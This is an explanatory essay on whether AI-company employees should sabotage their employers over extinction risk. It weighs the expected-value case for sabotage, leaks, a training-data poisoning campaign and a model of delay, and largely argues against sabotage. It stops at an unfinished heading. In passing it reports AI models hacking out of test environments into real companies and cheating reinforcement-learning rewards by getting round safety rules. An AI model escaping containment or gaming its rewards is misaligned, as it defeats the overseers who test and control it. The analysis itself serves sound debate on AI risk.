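# Sabotage by AI-company employees as a response to AI extinction risk: the argument, its ethics and its practical limits

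## What worried employees believe and what options they have

Sabotage by employees of AI companies is one proposed response to extinction risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills all or nearly all humans. Here, "AI companies" means the firms that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some current employees who build these models say publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Outsiders ask why employees who believe this do not obstruct the work from inside by damaging it or giving away its secrets. The debate also covers milder acts, from complaining to a manager to resigning in public, and participants often use the word "sabotage" for quite different things.

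### What staff have said in public

The plainest statements came in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one.

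Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI systems, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks was writing in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He said that researchers can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them. He also pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies.

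Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at no less than 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". He was speaking in one of a series of videos that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former staff. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* described the series in late September. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, gave no number in his video but thought it "anybody's guess" whether AI would lead to a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or the death of everyone.

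These figures measure different things. Hubinger's covers the next ten years, while Nanda's, as reported, has no time limit. Marks gave no probability, and his "similarly bad outcomes" includes more than extinction. The claims from better-known people in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also differ. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. The 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that people survive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that month, made a conditional prediction that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and most people could then die.

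Nobody calculates the probability of AI causing extinction from past cases, since there are none. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts shows how unreliable the estimates are. In Nolan's summary, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but a 10% chance that this would happen because humans lost control of advanced AI. The second answer should be smaller, because loss of control is only one route to such an outcome. According to Axios, people inside a company can say 10% to mean that they are enormously uncertain about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a safety engineer quoting the odds that an aircraft will crash. Both readings give grounds for alarm, but they differ in how much a single person could rely on the number when choosing to do something drastic and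 irreversible.

Goedecke argues in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people who warn of AI extinction risk are sincere. His view is useful evidence because he does not share their belief and finds the scenario "too silly to credit". Some critics think the warnings are publicity, meant to raise the companies' valuations or to invite regulation that would favour the incumbents. But Goedecke notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to shape the field's safety culture, has been publishing on the danger since at least 2008, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed to profit from it.

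He also explains why people who sincerely fear AI go on building it. An AI powerful enough to end humanity might also be powerful enough to save it, and if somebody is going to build one, researchers who trust their own company more than its rivals have a reason to want it to be first. On some theories, the first company to make a self-improving AI would soon be able to stop everyone else. Marks attributed the continued building to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, rejects part of this defence. He told Reuters that the companies overplay how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Even so, someone who thinks AI may kill everyone can consistently work for an AI company if they believe that company is the best hope of preventing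 it.

### How far their colleagues agree

Hubinger's "we" covers fewer people than it seems to. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, but that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as quoted by TechSpot. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote in the same month that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). If Clark meant this literally, a senior person at one of the leading companies had not seriously considered the question until the autumn of 2026. That doesn't fit well with Marks's rule that concern rises with rank, though Marks may know Anthropic best.

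Other employees have considered extinction risk and reached different conclusions. In an online discussion in 2025, one OpenAI employee said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny and felt good about speeding up the work. Someone who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable favoured a global moratorium over the present course, but kept the job because Anthropic's influence seemed to justify speeding up AI development. For other employees, AI is simply a job. As in most industries, a company that grows very fast hires many people who bring the habits of their last employer, and at AI companies these recruits have no settled view about extinction.

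By late 2026 the worry had spread. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer thought the companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources who knew the internal debates. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Signing the July letter did not commit anyone to a probability of extinction, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than people who don't. Even so, the disagreement matters, because an employee who secretly obstructs the work is overriding colleagues who have seen much the same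 evidence, some of whom are just as frightened but have reached a different conclusion about what to do.

### The parts of an AI company

An employee's options depend on what the company has. Its main product is a set of billions of numbers called model weights. A current AI model turns a user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into words. The weights are stored in computer files, so anyone who copies the files has the model.

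The company finds the weights through a training run. In the first stage, pre-training, computers feed the model huge amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, shift every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards it for passing tests. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, but Mills describes a known fault in it. More capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, and sometimes get round safety rules to do it.

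Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, often for months. Chips and electricity are expensive and scarce, so only a few firms can do it. Running the finished model for one user takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Weights are valuable to a thief, and dangerous in the wrong hands, mostly because whoever has them can run the model without the computing power needed to train it.

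A company may train a model and keep it for its own researchers instead of releasing it, and Mills reports a debate about doing this with the strongest models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the model. An employee who fears only misuse by the public can be content when the company cancels a launch, but one who fears that the company will lose control of the model, or that the model will help build a more dangerous successor, has to object earlier, to the training run or to internal use.

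Employees divide roughly into capabilities staff, who make models more capable, and safety staff, who try to make models behave well, test them for dangerous abilities and monitor what they do. Hubinger and Marks belong to the safety side, while Coxon worked on how to train models. The two kinds of work overlap, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Companies also employ engineers who keep the data centres running, and security, legal, policy and sales staff. All these employees, and many contractors, are insiders, meaning people with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or information. Insiders differ greatly in what they know and what they can access. A safety researcher may be the first to see an alarming test result but have no role in training the model, while an engineer who worked on the training may never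 see the result.

### Seven options

An employee who has concluded that the work is too dangerous can respond in at least seven ways. The mildest is internal objection, which means telling managers or colleagues that a decision is wrong. The next is conscientious objection, which means openly refusing to do particular work on moral grounds while keeping the job. Resignation ends the employee's part in the work, with or without a public explanation. Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, either inside the company, such as a board member, or outside it, such as a regulator.

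A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential material to outsiders, whatever the motive, so it can be an act of conscience, a favour to a rival or gossip. Withheld effort means doing less or worse work than one could. It is open if the employee announces it, as in a work-to-rule, where staff do only what their contracts require, and covert otherwise. Sabotage is deliberately and covertly damaging or obstructing the work one is paid to do.

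Three questions distinguish these acts better than a scale from mild to severe: whether the employee acts openly, whether the act informs or obstructs, and whether it is lawful. Acting openly gives other people a chance to respond and gives the employee a chance to learn of a mistake. An employee who informs leaves the decision to someone else, such as a board, a regulator or the public, while one who obstructs tries to settle the matter directly. Whether the act is lawful determines much of what the employee stands to lose, but not whether the act is right.

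| Option | Open or covert | Informs or obstructs | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Open, inside the company | Informs | Yes, in general |
| Conscientious objection | Open | Obstructs, to the extent of one person's labour | Usually, though the employer may be free to dismiss |
| Resignation | Open | Withdraws one person's labour; informs if the employee gives reasons | Yes, in general |
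| Whistleblowing | Either | Informs | Depends on the recipient, the material and the country |
| Leak | Usually covert | Informs, or hands over a capability | Usually a breach of contract, sometimes a crime |
| Withheld effort | Either | Obstructs | Depends on the contract when open; usually a breach when covert |
| Sabotage | Covert | Obstructs | No |

Some acts fit two rows, and some fit none neatly. Hubinger's post, for example, counts as whistleblowing on a broad reading, if legislators and voters are among the people who could act on his warning. He wrote it under his own name, and it contained no secret. It wasn't a leak, because he revealed a belief and, as far as anyone has reported, disclosed no document.

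### Hard cases

A capabilities researcher who comes to think the next model is too dangerous could quietly do half the work she is capable of. Forum readers argued over nearly the same case in 2026, under a post titled *OpenAI employees*. OpenAI had agreed to do military work that Anthropic had refused on ethical grounds, so extinction was only part of the complaint. Others were saying that OpenAI's staff had a duty to quit, but the post argued that they need only "stop doing good work".

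Several readers thought this worse than quitting. One called resignation "a far lower bar" than staying on and dishonourably trying to make things go wrong, because employees imply to their colleagues every day that they are all on the same side. Another replied that employees agree to do certain work for pay and don't promise to maximise the employer's interests. On that view, they may choose whether to take pride in the job, and a company that wants more than the contract requires has to earn it. A commenter distinguished a work-to-rule, which requires no lies, from "corporate sabotage", meaning acts that are dishonest or worse.

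The slow researcher falls between these. She damages nothing, but she knows her manager is planning around effort she has decided not to give. This is best called covert withheld effort. It falls short of sabotage because even half her effort leaves the company with more than it would have had if she had never joined. If she falsifies a result, or takes on work that others are waiting for with no intention of finishing it, she leaves the project worse off than it would have been without her, and that is sabotage. Her intention doesn't distinguish the two, since she wants delay in both cases.

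A worried employee who works slowly on a safety team delays the tests and safeguards she wants more of. One participant in the forum dispute called holding back on alignment research one of the worst things a person could do. The line between safety work and capabilities work is also blurred, so she may not be able to tell which she is slowing.

A conscientious objector, who refuses a task and says why, is an easier case. Suppose a manager asks a researcher to help train a model to do AI research by itself, and he refuses because he thinks this is unsafe. The company loses his labour on the task, as it would if he had pretended to be busy, but because it knows he has refused, it can argue with him, move him to other work, give the task to somebody else or dismiss him. A manager who hears the same objection from several people also learns something about the project. If the researcher gave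 a false excuse instead, he would be covertly withholding effort, and the company would not learn of his objection.

An employee who sends a safety memo to a journalist can be both leaking and whistleblowing. She is leaking if the memo is confidential and nobody authorised its release. She is also whistleblowing if it describes a danger and the journalist can bring that danger to the attention of people with the power to act. Leaking concerns permission and whistleblowing concerns purpose, so there is no need to choose between the two descriptions. Much depends on what the memo contains. The public could learn of a danger from a finding that a model deceived its testers, but a technical appendix on how the company trained the model may help a competitor build one. She could often leave out the appendix, which isn't needed for a warning. Whether the law protects her depends on such details,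 and on whether she went to a regulator or to the press.

The sources for Mills's report were in a similar position. They described internal debates to a journalist, who did not name them, and some may have broken confidentiality agreements by doing so. Readers learned that many staff doubted the safety of unreleased models, but learned nothing that would help them build one.

An employee who believes the company's newest model is too dangerous to exist might publish its weights online, hoping to expose the company or ruin its advantage. Unlike a leaked report, which would let other people judge the danger, this would give them the model itself.

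For somebody who fears extinction, releasing a model's weights is very likely to backfire. The company still has its own copy, its chips and its staff, so its work continues. Other people now have the model too, without paying for the training run, which was the main barrier in their way. The company's filters, monitoring and power to cut off users don't apply when others run the model on their own computers. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers little defence either, because whoever holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Nobody can recall the copies, so if the company later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can shut the model down only on its own machines.

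Publishing a model would add to the risks that worry these employees. They told Mills that the strongest internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests and that many colleagues thought them unsafe to release. Publication would release a model with fewer safeguards than any release the company would have chosen. It would make deliberate misuse easier, for instance in designing biological weapons, and create more places where the model might escape control or where people could use it to help build its successor. Rival companies that had been behind could start from a free copy of the leader's work.

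Leaking a model's weights might make investors hesitate to pay for the next training run if they expected that model to leak too. This is a guess about how investors would respond, while the spread of the leaked model is immediate and certain. A leak would also let independent researchers examine a model that the company had kept to itself. That is a real benefit, but a company or a government can get most of it by giving chosen outside testers access. If equally capable weights are already free to download, a leak adds little risk, but the employee also has little to expose.

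Publishing a model's weights makes more sense as a response to a different fear, that one company or government will hold overwhelming power because it alone has the strongest AI. Publication spreads that power. But it also worsens the fear of extinction, so an employee who has both fears has to decide which is greater.

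## The argument for sabotage and who has made it

An employee who fears extinction, and has ruled out publishing the model, could still try to damage the project itself. The strongest argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The project carries a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. The employee can obstruct it.
3. Obstructing it would lower that chance.
4. No less harmful act would do as well.
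5. Stakes this large outweigh the employee's duties to the employer.

If all five premises are true, the employee is morally permitted to sabotage the project, and perhaps obligated to. The argument doesn't require certainty that AI will kill everyone, or hostility to the company. But it fails if any premise is false, so someone can be as frightened of AI as Hubinger is and still reject it.

### Why the premises are attractive

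Some of the people who work on the project say it is dangerous, so an outsider can't easily dismiss the claim as ignorance. Employees also have access that protesters lack, so one of them could plausibly obstruct the work. And if companies are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it, slowing the project would seem to leave more time for safety research and legislation.

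The record of milder acts makes sabotage look like the only option left. As Nolan notes, other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did, and the companies went on training models. An internal objection would also tell executives little that they don't already believe. Two days before Coxon announced his resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), people at the companies were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. An employee could conclude from this that management agrees about the danger but will carry on anyway.

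An employment contract is a promise to the employer, and most people think it is right to break a promise to save a life. The lives at risk here include those of the employer and everyone else at the company.

### The expected-value sum

The last premise gets much of its force from a short calculation. The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Let *p* be the chance that the project kills everyone, *f* the fraction of that chance that sabotage would remove, and *N* the number of people alive. Then:

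expected lives saved = *p* × *f* × *N*

Take 10% for *p*, which is the bottom of Hubinger's range, and suppose that the sabotage removes only a thousandth of the danger. With about 8 billion people alive, the result is 0.1 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000, or 800,000 lives. (Hubinger was talking about AI in general, so the figure for one company's project would be lower.)

If the sabotage destroys $1 billion worth of work, the loss is equivalent to 100 lives at $10 million per life saved, which is close to the value American regulators use. Even an act that removed a millionth of the danger would save 800 lives in expectation, eight times the loss. The employee's career and liberty would add little to the loss in this calculation, and the expected benefit is far larger if it also includes the future generations that extinction would prevent.

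The same arithmetic undermines a common excuse for staying in the job. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imaginary engineer who expects everyone to die but thinks his own actions barely affect the odds, and who meanwhile enjoys the money and the company of important people. Even a tiny effect may matter, because if his work adds one chance in a million to the risk of extinction, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths.

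Critics find this reasoning alarming because it has no obvious stopping point. *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a partisan blog post from Dossier written after attacks on the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, argues that a consistent utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce) who assigns even a modest probability to extinction has "no logical ceiling on justified action". The same calculation would support violence as readily as sabotage.

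Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, replies that the size of the danger doesn't make an act effective. He compares unlawful force to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however sure the parent is of the diagnosis. In his view, impeding one researcher or one company doesn't change where AI is heading, since others would do the work. In terms of the sum, he thinks *f* is roughly zero, and zero times 8 billion is zero. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks fear of extinction leads directly to force, but it rests on a fact about the industry, so a critic can still ask what he would say about an act that worked. His partial answer is that people can predict and avoid lawful force in a way that they can't avoid private force.

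*f* could also be negative. If sabotage at a careful company moved the work to a careless one, the same multiplication would give 800,000 deaths. Suppose an employee thinks sabotage has a 51% chance of removing a thousandth of the danger and a 49% chance of adding as much. The expected gain is 2% of 800,000, or 16,000 lives, so on this calculation the employee should still go ahead. But if those odds are off by two percentage points, sabotage could do more harm than good in expectation. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical when a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs everything else. The particular problem here is that nobody can estimate *f* nearly precisely enough for the calculation.

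### How likely is the catastrophe?

People who fear that AI will kill everyone imagine it happening in several ways. The philosophical paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two main routes. One is accident and misuse, such as AI helping somebody make a new and highly lethal pathogen. The other, which gets more attention, is an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do, and an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running. Goedecke considers an engineered plague the most plausible means, followed by nuclear war, though he notes that a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors for the AI to deal with.

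Experts disagree widely about the odds. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarises 1,321 AI researchers' answers to one survey question. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Estimates by superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, differ from those of subject experts by a factor of about ten. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both well-known researchers. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI models, and their median answer was 10%. The models have probably picked up this figure from human writing, including the published surveys, so their answers are not independent evidence.

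Most of this disagreement matters little to the expected-value calculation. Replacing 10% with the researchers' median of 5% halves the result to 400,000 lives, and even a 0.1% risk leaves 8,000. The wording of the survey question matters more, because it also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people might survive. An employee who treats the survey's 5% as the chance that everyone dies therefore overestimates that chance by an unknown amount.

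Some critics think the chance of extinction is close to zero, at least with the present kind of AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that the talk of extinction is really about one narrow class of AI agents. An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use agents safely. The dangerous ones, in his account, have hacking tools and few restrictions, and run for days without supervision. Newport thinks these could do great harm, but that language-model agents can't become superintelligent on their own because the models' abilities are too uneven. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing the dangerous kind with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

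If he is right, the remedy is to drop one type of product, and an employee who damaged the whole project would be attacking mostly harmless work. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), the security experts thought the incidents so far called for tighter oversight, not panic.

But the worried employees mostly fear what comes after today's agents. Yudkowsky describes a process in which language models become good enough at half-blind tinkering to design a slightly smarter AI, which then designs a smarter one. Uneven abilities would prevent this only if the models stayed bad at AI research, and Newport gives no reason to expect that. Past incidents can't settle the question either, since even Yudkowsky says current AIs are not deadly on that scale. Goedecke has a different doubt. He argues that today's language models are much more human-like than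 the alien minds in the original scenarios, though he concedes that the behaviour of AI agents seems to bear out many of the early worries.

Other critics object mainly to the attention the number gets. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This may be a good reason to spend research money differently, but it doesn't change the probability of extinction. Goedecke replies that people can worry about several risks at once.

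A reasonable person can therefore put the danger at several per cent, although nobody can show that this figure is correct. That is enough to support the first premise as stated, but the premise covers only the danger of going ahead. The employee also has to consider what would happen if the project stopped.

### What stopping would cost

Advanced AI might cure diseases, so people could die during a delay whom it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths. For someone who counts only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 30 million divided by 8 billion, or just under 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred, the threshold falls to less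 than 0.01 points.

So an employee who puts the risk at 10% can expect AI to bring enormous medical benefits and still favour delay, if the delay reduces the risk somewhat. The objection is stronger against someone who thinks the risk is well below 1%, or who expects companies to spend the extra year making models more capable but no easier to control.

Someone who also values the distant future can reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards utilitarianism, and that some of them imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs. If that future is valuable enough, a utilitarian might accept a serious risk of human extinction to reach it. Both this utilitarian and the saboteur multiply a small probability by a vast number, but the saboteur counts the lives that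 extinction would end and the utilitarian counts the happy minds that AI might create. Arithmetic can't settle their disagreement, because the result depends on which of these speculative quantities is used.

A stronger objection is that humanity may need superintelligence to survive in the long term. Goedecke reports that many AI researchers believe this, provided the superintelligence is aligned. On this view, the first premise leaves out the risk of extinction without superintelligence. If the chance of extinction is 10% with the project and 15% without it, stopping the project would raise the risk, even though the project is dangerous.

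The obvious reply is that the help need not come soon. Humans have survived natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes for about 300,000 years, so one is very unlikely to wipe them out in the next decade. Nuclear war and engineered plagues are more pressing, but Goedecke thinks a hostile AI would be most likely to kill people in these two ways, so it is far from clear that hurrying towards superintelligence reduces the risk from them. Someone can therefore believe that humanity will eventually need a safe superintelligence and still want to build it slowly.

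Delay is less attractive to someone who thinks a rival will build a dangerous AI first. An employee who trusts their own company most, and expects the winner of the race to be able to stop everyone else, will think that the company's project lowers the overall risk and that sabotaging it would be a disaster. But staff at every leading company can say the same about their own employer, and they can't all be right. Coxon had worked at two of them and concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly".

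### Who has proposed obstructing the work

The argument is more common among people who don't fear AI than among those who do. Goedecke mentions critics who thought the warnings had to be insincere, because anyone who meant them would be bombing data centres. These critics run the five-premise argument backwards, inferring a lack of belief from a lack of drastic acts. The inference is weak because a sincere believer can reject any of the other four premises. Yudkowsky says that people who accept a fair chance of disaster rarely have trouble seeing this, and that those who insist violence must follow are usually not on the side trying to prevent extinction.

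Policy researchers use "sabotage" to mean interference by one country with another's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "threat of sabotage" in which each country holds back its AI development because rivals would interfere if it advanced too fast. The threat could work without any actual damage, provided that the countries could see one another's progress. A government can announce a threat, bargain over it and drop it when the other side complies. An employee acting in secret can't do any of this, so the case for deterrence between states lends little support to sabotage by individuals.

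The forum post *OpenAI employees* comes closest to a direct appeal to staff, calling on them to stop doing good work. Apart from the complaint about military work, much of it attacked Altman's character. Extinction came up only in passing, when the author doubted the value of America "winning" an AI race that everyone was fairly likely to lose. The post's practical argument was that employees had little to fear from being fired during an AI boom. Some of its suggestions involved pretending as well as working less hard, which started the dispute about honesty in the comments. The author later admitted writing it quickly and asked whether to replace it with a better version.

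One commenter came closer than the author to the argument from extinction, saying that "the less well leading AGI labs operate, the better", because weaker leaders would mean more time before AI matched human abilities. Others objected that a less scrupulous company would take the lead. Another commenter, who already thought OpenAI was destructive, had once considered joining it intending to do a bad job. They called it a close decision ethically, but chose not to make the sacrifice for something that was only "likely positive in effect". They added that they would not turn on an employer they had joined in good faith unless the fate of the world was at stake and they were much more confident than they were then.

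Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, gives fear of extinction as its reason for asking people who run websites to help corrupt the data that AI companies collect for training. According to Futurism, its website cites Hinton in calling machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and says the project intends to damage AI systems in response. One anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If the source is right, some members may be covertly damaging their own employers' models with the help of outsiders, which would count as sabotage.

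The project's supporters think milder measures such as regulation can't be enough now that the technology is so widely available, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. But this argument makes it harder to see what the damage would achieve. The same anonymous source said there was "no way to stop the advance of this technology" and that only weapons were left. Futurism questioned whether enough websites would take part and whether companies would simply filter out the bad data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of collateral damage, since chatbots already repeat nonsense too often. Even a successful attack might make a model less reliable without making it less dangerous, and a person who fears losing control of AI has little reason to want it less reliable.

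### Whether any employee has done it

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an employee sabotaging a leading AI company over extinction risk. The employees known to have acted on this fear have resigned, signed letters or spoken out. The attacks on Altman's home don't qualify because Dossier's account does not identify the suspects as OpenAI employees, and investigators had not confirmed a motive when the post appeared.

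To confirm a case, someone would have to show that an employee did deliberate damage and that fear of extinction was the reason, and either could be hard to show. Complex projects often run late or fail for innocent reasons. A company that caught a saboteur might dismiss them quietly to avoid worrying its investors, and the saboteur would have good reason to keep quiet too. Even a saboteur who confessed might claim to have acted from fear of extinction when the real motive was a grudge.

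Large-scale destruction would probably lead to a prosecution or at least a news story, so the lack of any known case suggests that it is rare or has never happened. Secretly withholding effort would leave almost no trace, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it is rare. Some employees may be doing less than they could because they fear the result, without anyone else knowing.

Sabotage may also be rare because the people most inclined to it don't work at AI companies. In 2025 a forum post called *safety researchers should take a public stance* asked worried employees to speak out against the race to superintelligence. One commenter suggested that people who think a ban is the most important goal have little reason to work at an AI company, while those who prefer gradual improvement would be unwise to give up their influence inside one. An employee who accepts all five premises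 would have to belong to a small third group of people who believe the company's work is disastrous but still work there.

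## Whether sabotage would lower the risk

An employee could badly damage an AI project without making extinction less likely, because other people may do the work instead. This replacement effect is the main reason to doubt that sabotage would help. Its strength depends on whether the employee sabotages one person's work, a project or a whole company.

### The replacement effect

When a researcher leaves an AI company, the company loses that person's work until it hires a replacement, and then any difference in productivity between the two. If hiring takes three months and the replacement is 90% as productive, the company loses three months of the researcher's work and a tenth of it from then on. A researcher with rare skills is harder to replace, but probably not for long. Yudkowsky describes AI researchers as looking for pieces of a puzzle. If the one about to find the next piece choked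 on a chicken bone, he writes, somebody else would find a different piece a few months later.

Some steps in research also have to happen one after another, so doubling a company's researchers doesn't double its speed, and losing 5% of them usually slows it by less than 5%.

A saboteur can set a company back further than someone who resigns, because sabotage may also destroy colleagues' work. But if an employee got past the company's security and ruined a training run, the company would still have its chips, its staff and most of what they had learned, so a second attempt should go faster. If the company abandoned the project, it could use the same chips and people for the next one. The sabotage would delay the company, but one person probably could not make the setback permanent.

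The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in July 2026, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, that removing even an entire AI company, whichever one it was, would slow AI progress by less than 10%. At that rate, an advance that would otherwise take two years would be delayed by less than three months. He thought even this estimate relied on the implausible assumption that the company's staff and computing power would go unused. More likely, the staff would move elsewhere, its funding would stop, and the firms that rent out computing power would find other customers. Progress might then speed up, because the leading project would have more talent and chips.

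Alexander shows no calculation, so his figure is an informed guess, but the chip market supports his general point. Yudkowsky notes that AI companies want more chips than Nvidia, the main supplier, has to sell. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy its share of the chips. Yudkowsky also argues that Google would fire and replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if Hassabis tried to shut it down. A single employee has much less power than Hassabis, and Alexander's estimate is for the complete disappearance of a company, so one act of sabotage would presumably slow the field by much less than 10%.

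### A simple model of delay

Suppose the leading company is *g* months ahead of the next one, and sabotage costs it *d* months. Without sabotage, the leader would reach some dangerous level of capability at time *T*, and its rival would reach it at *T* + *g*. After the sabotage, the leader arrives at *T* + *d* instead. The world gets the dangerous AI at whichever of these two times is earlier, so:

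delay to the frontier = the smaller of *d* and *g*

Here the frontier means the most capable AI that anyone has built.

| Leader's lead (*g*) | Time lost (*d*) | Frontier slips by | Who arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | The original leader, by one month |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2 months | The rival, by four months |
| None | 6 months | Nothing | The rival, by six months |

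Sabotaging a company in second place doesn't delay the frontier. Sabotaging the top two companies delays it only until a third catches up. If the second company is two months behind the leader and the third is five months behind, setting the first two back six months each delays the frontier by five months.

The delay is useful only if people spend it making AI safer, and sabotage that sets the leading company back too far can increase the risk by letting a more careless rival overtake it. As an invented example, suppose the leader has a 10% chance of causing extinction and the rival, two months behind, has a 12% chance. Suppose too that each month of delay lowers either figure by a quarter of a percentage point, because researchers and legislators use the time. Sabotage that delays the leader by one month reduces the risk to 9.75%. Sabotage that delays it by six months lets the rival finish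 first, two months later than the leader would have, and the risk rises to 11.5%.

If the careless company leads, the same six-month loss reduces the risk from 12% to 9.5%. The case for sabotage is therefore strongest at a careless company with a careful rival close behind. An employee would have to judge both companies correctly, and would probably know much less about the rival.

### Where the model is too simple

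The model treats the two companies as independent, but they learn from each other. If the rival relies on seeing which of the leader's methods work, slowing the leader slows the rival too. In the extreme case, the rival always stays two months behind, and setting the leader back six months delays the frontier by the full six months. This is probably the best reason to think the simple formula understates what sabotage could do.

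Staff moves would instead shorten the delay. If researchers take their skills from the damaged company to its rival, the rival might reach dangerous AI one month after the leader's original date rather than two. In Alexander's more pessimistic case, the rival gains so much that dangerous AI arrives earlier than it would have without the sabotage.

Employees could achieve more by acting together. If staff at every leading company set their employers back six months, no rival could immediately take the lead, and progress at the frontier would be delayed by six months. But a secret plan of that size would require people at competing firms to trust one another with evidence of serious misconduct. It would also have to extend beyond one country. In comments that Alexander quotes, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the publication Transformer, described two coordination problems. American companies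 compete with one another, and America competes with China. In the argument he describes, Chinese companies would carry on even if every American company stopped. The delay could then be no longer than America's lead.

The model also assumes that every month of delay is worth the same. In 2023 some people argued for holding off on a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, because even six months might then help researchers a lot. Alexander thinks this argument has aged well, but he also sees a problem with it. Waiting another year would always bring better AI to help with the research, and at some point it would be too late. A saboteur would have to judge when to act without being able to consult many people.

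The strongest practical case for sabotage is that even a short delay at a critical moment might lower the risk. But it would do so only if the people in charge of the best models spent the extra time on safety. Managers could move staff and computing power to alignment research during an announced pause, whereas after sabotage they would have to find and repair the damage while under pressure to catch up.

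Sabotage might also use up time that the leading company would have spent on safety anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a plan in which one company builds a lead of one to six months and then pauses for that long to do alignment research. Alexander, who summarises the plan, expects the research to be rushed and inadequate, but sabotage could leave even less time for it. A company with a two-month lead can pause for two months without falling behind, but if sabotage sets it back a month, it can pause for only one. If the company would have used its whole lead on safety, sabotage replaces a month of safety research with a month of repairs, without delaying the frontier.

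### How sabotage could make things worse

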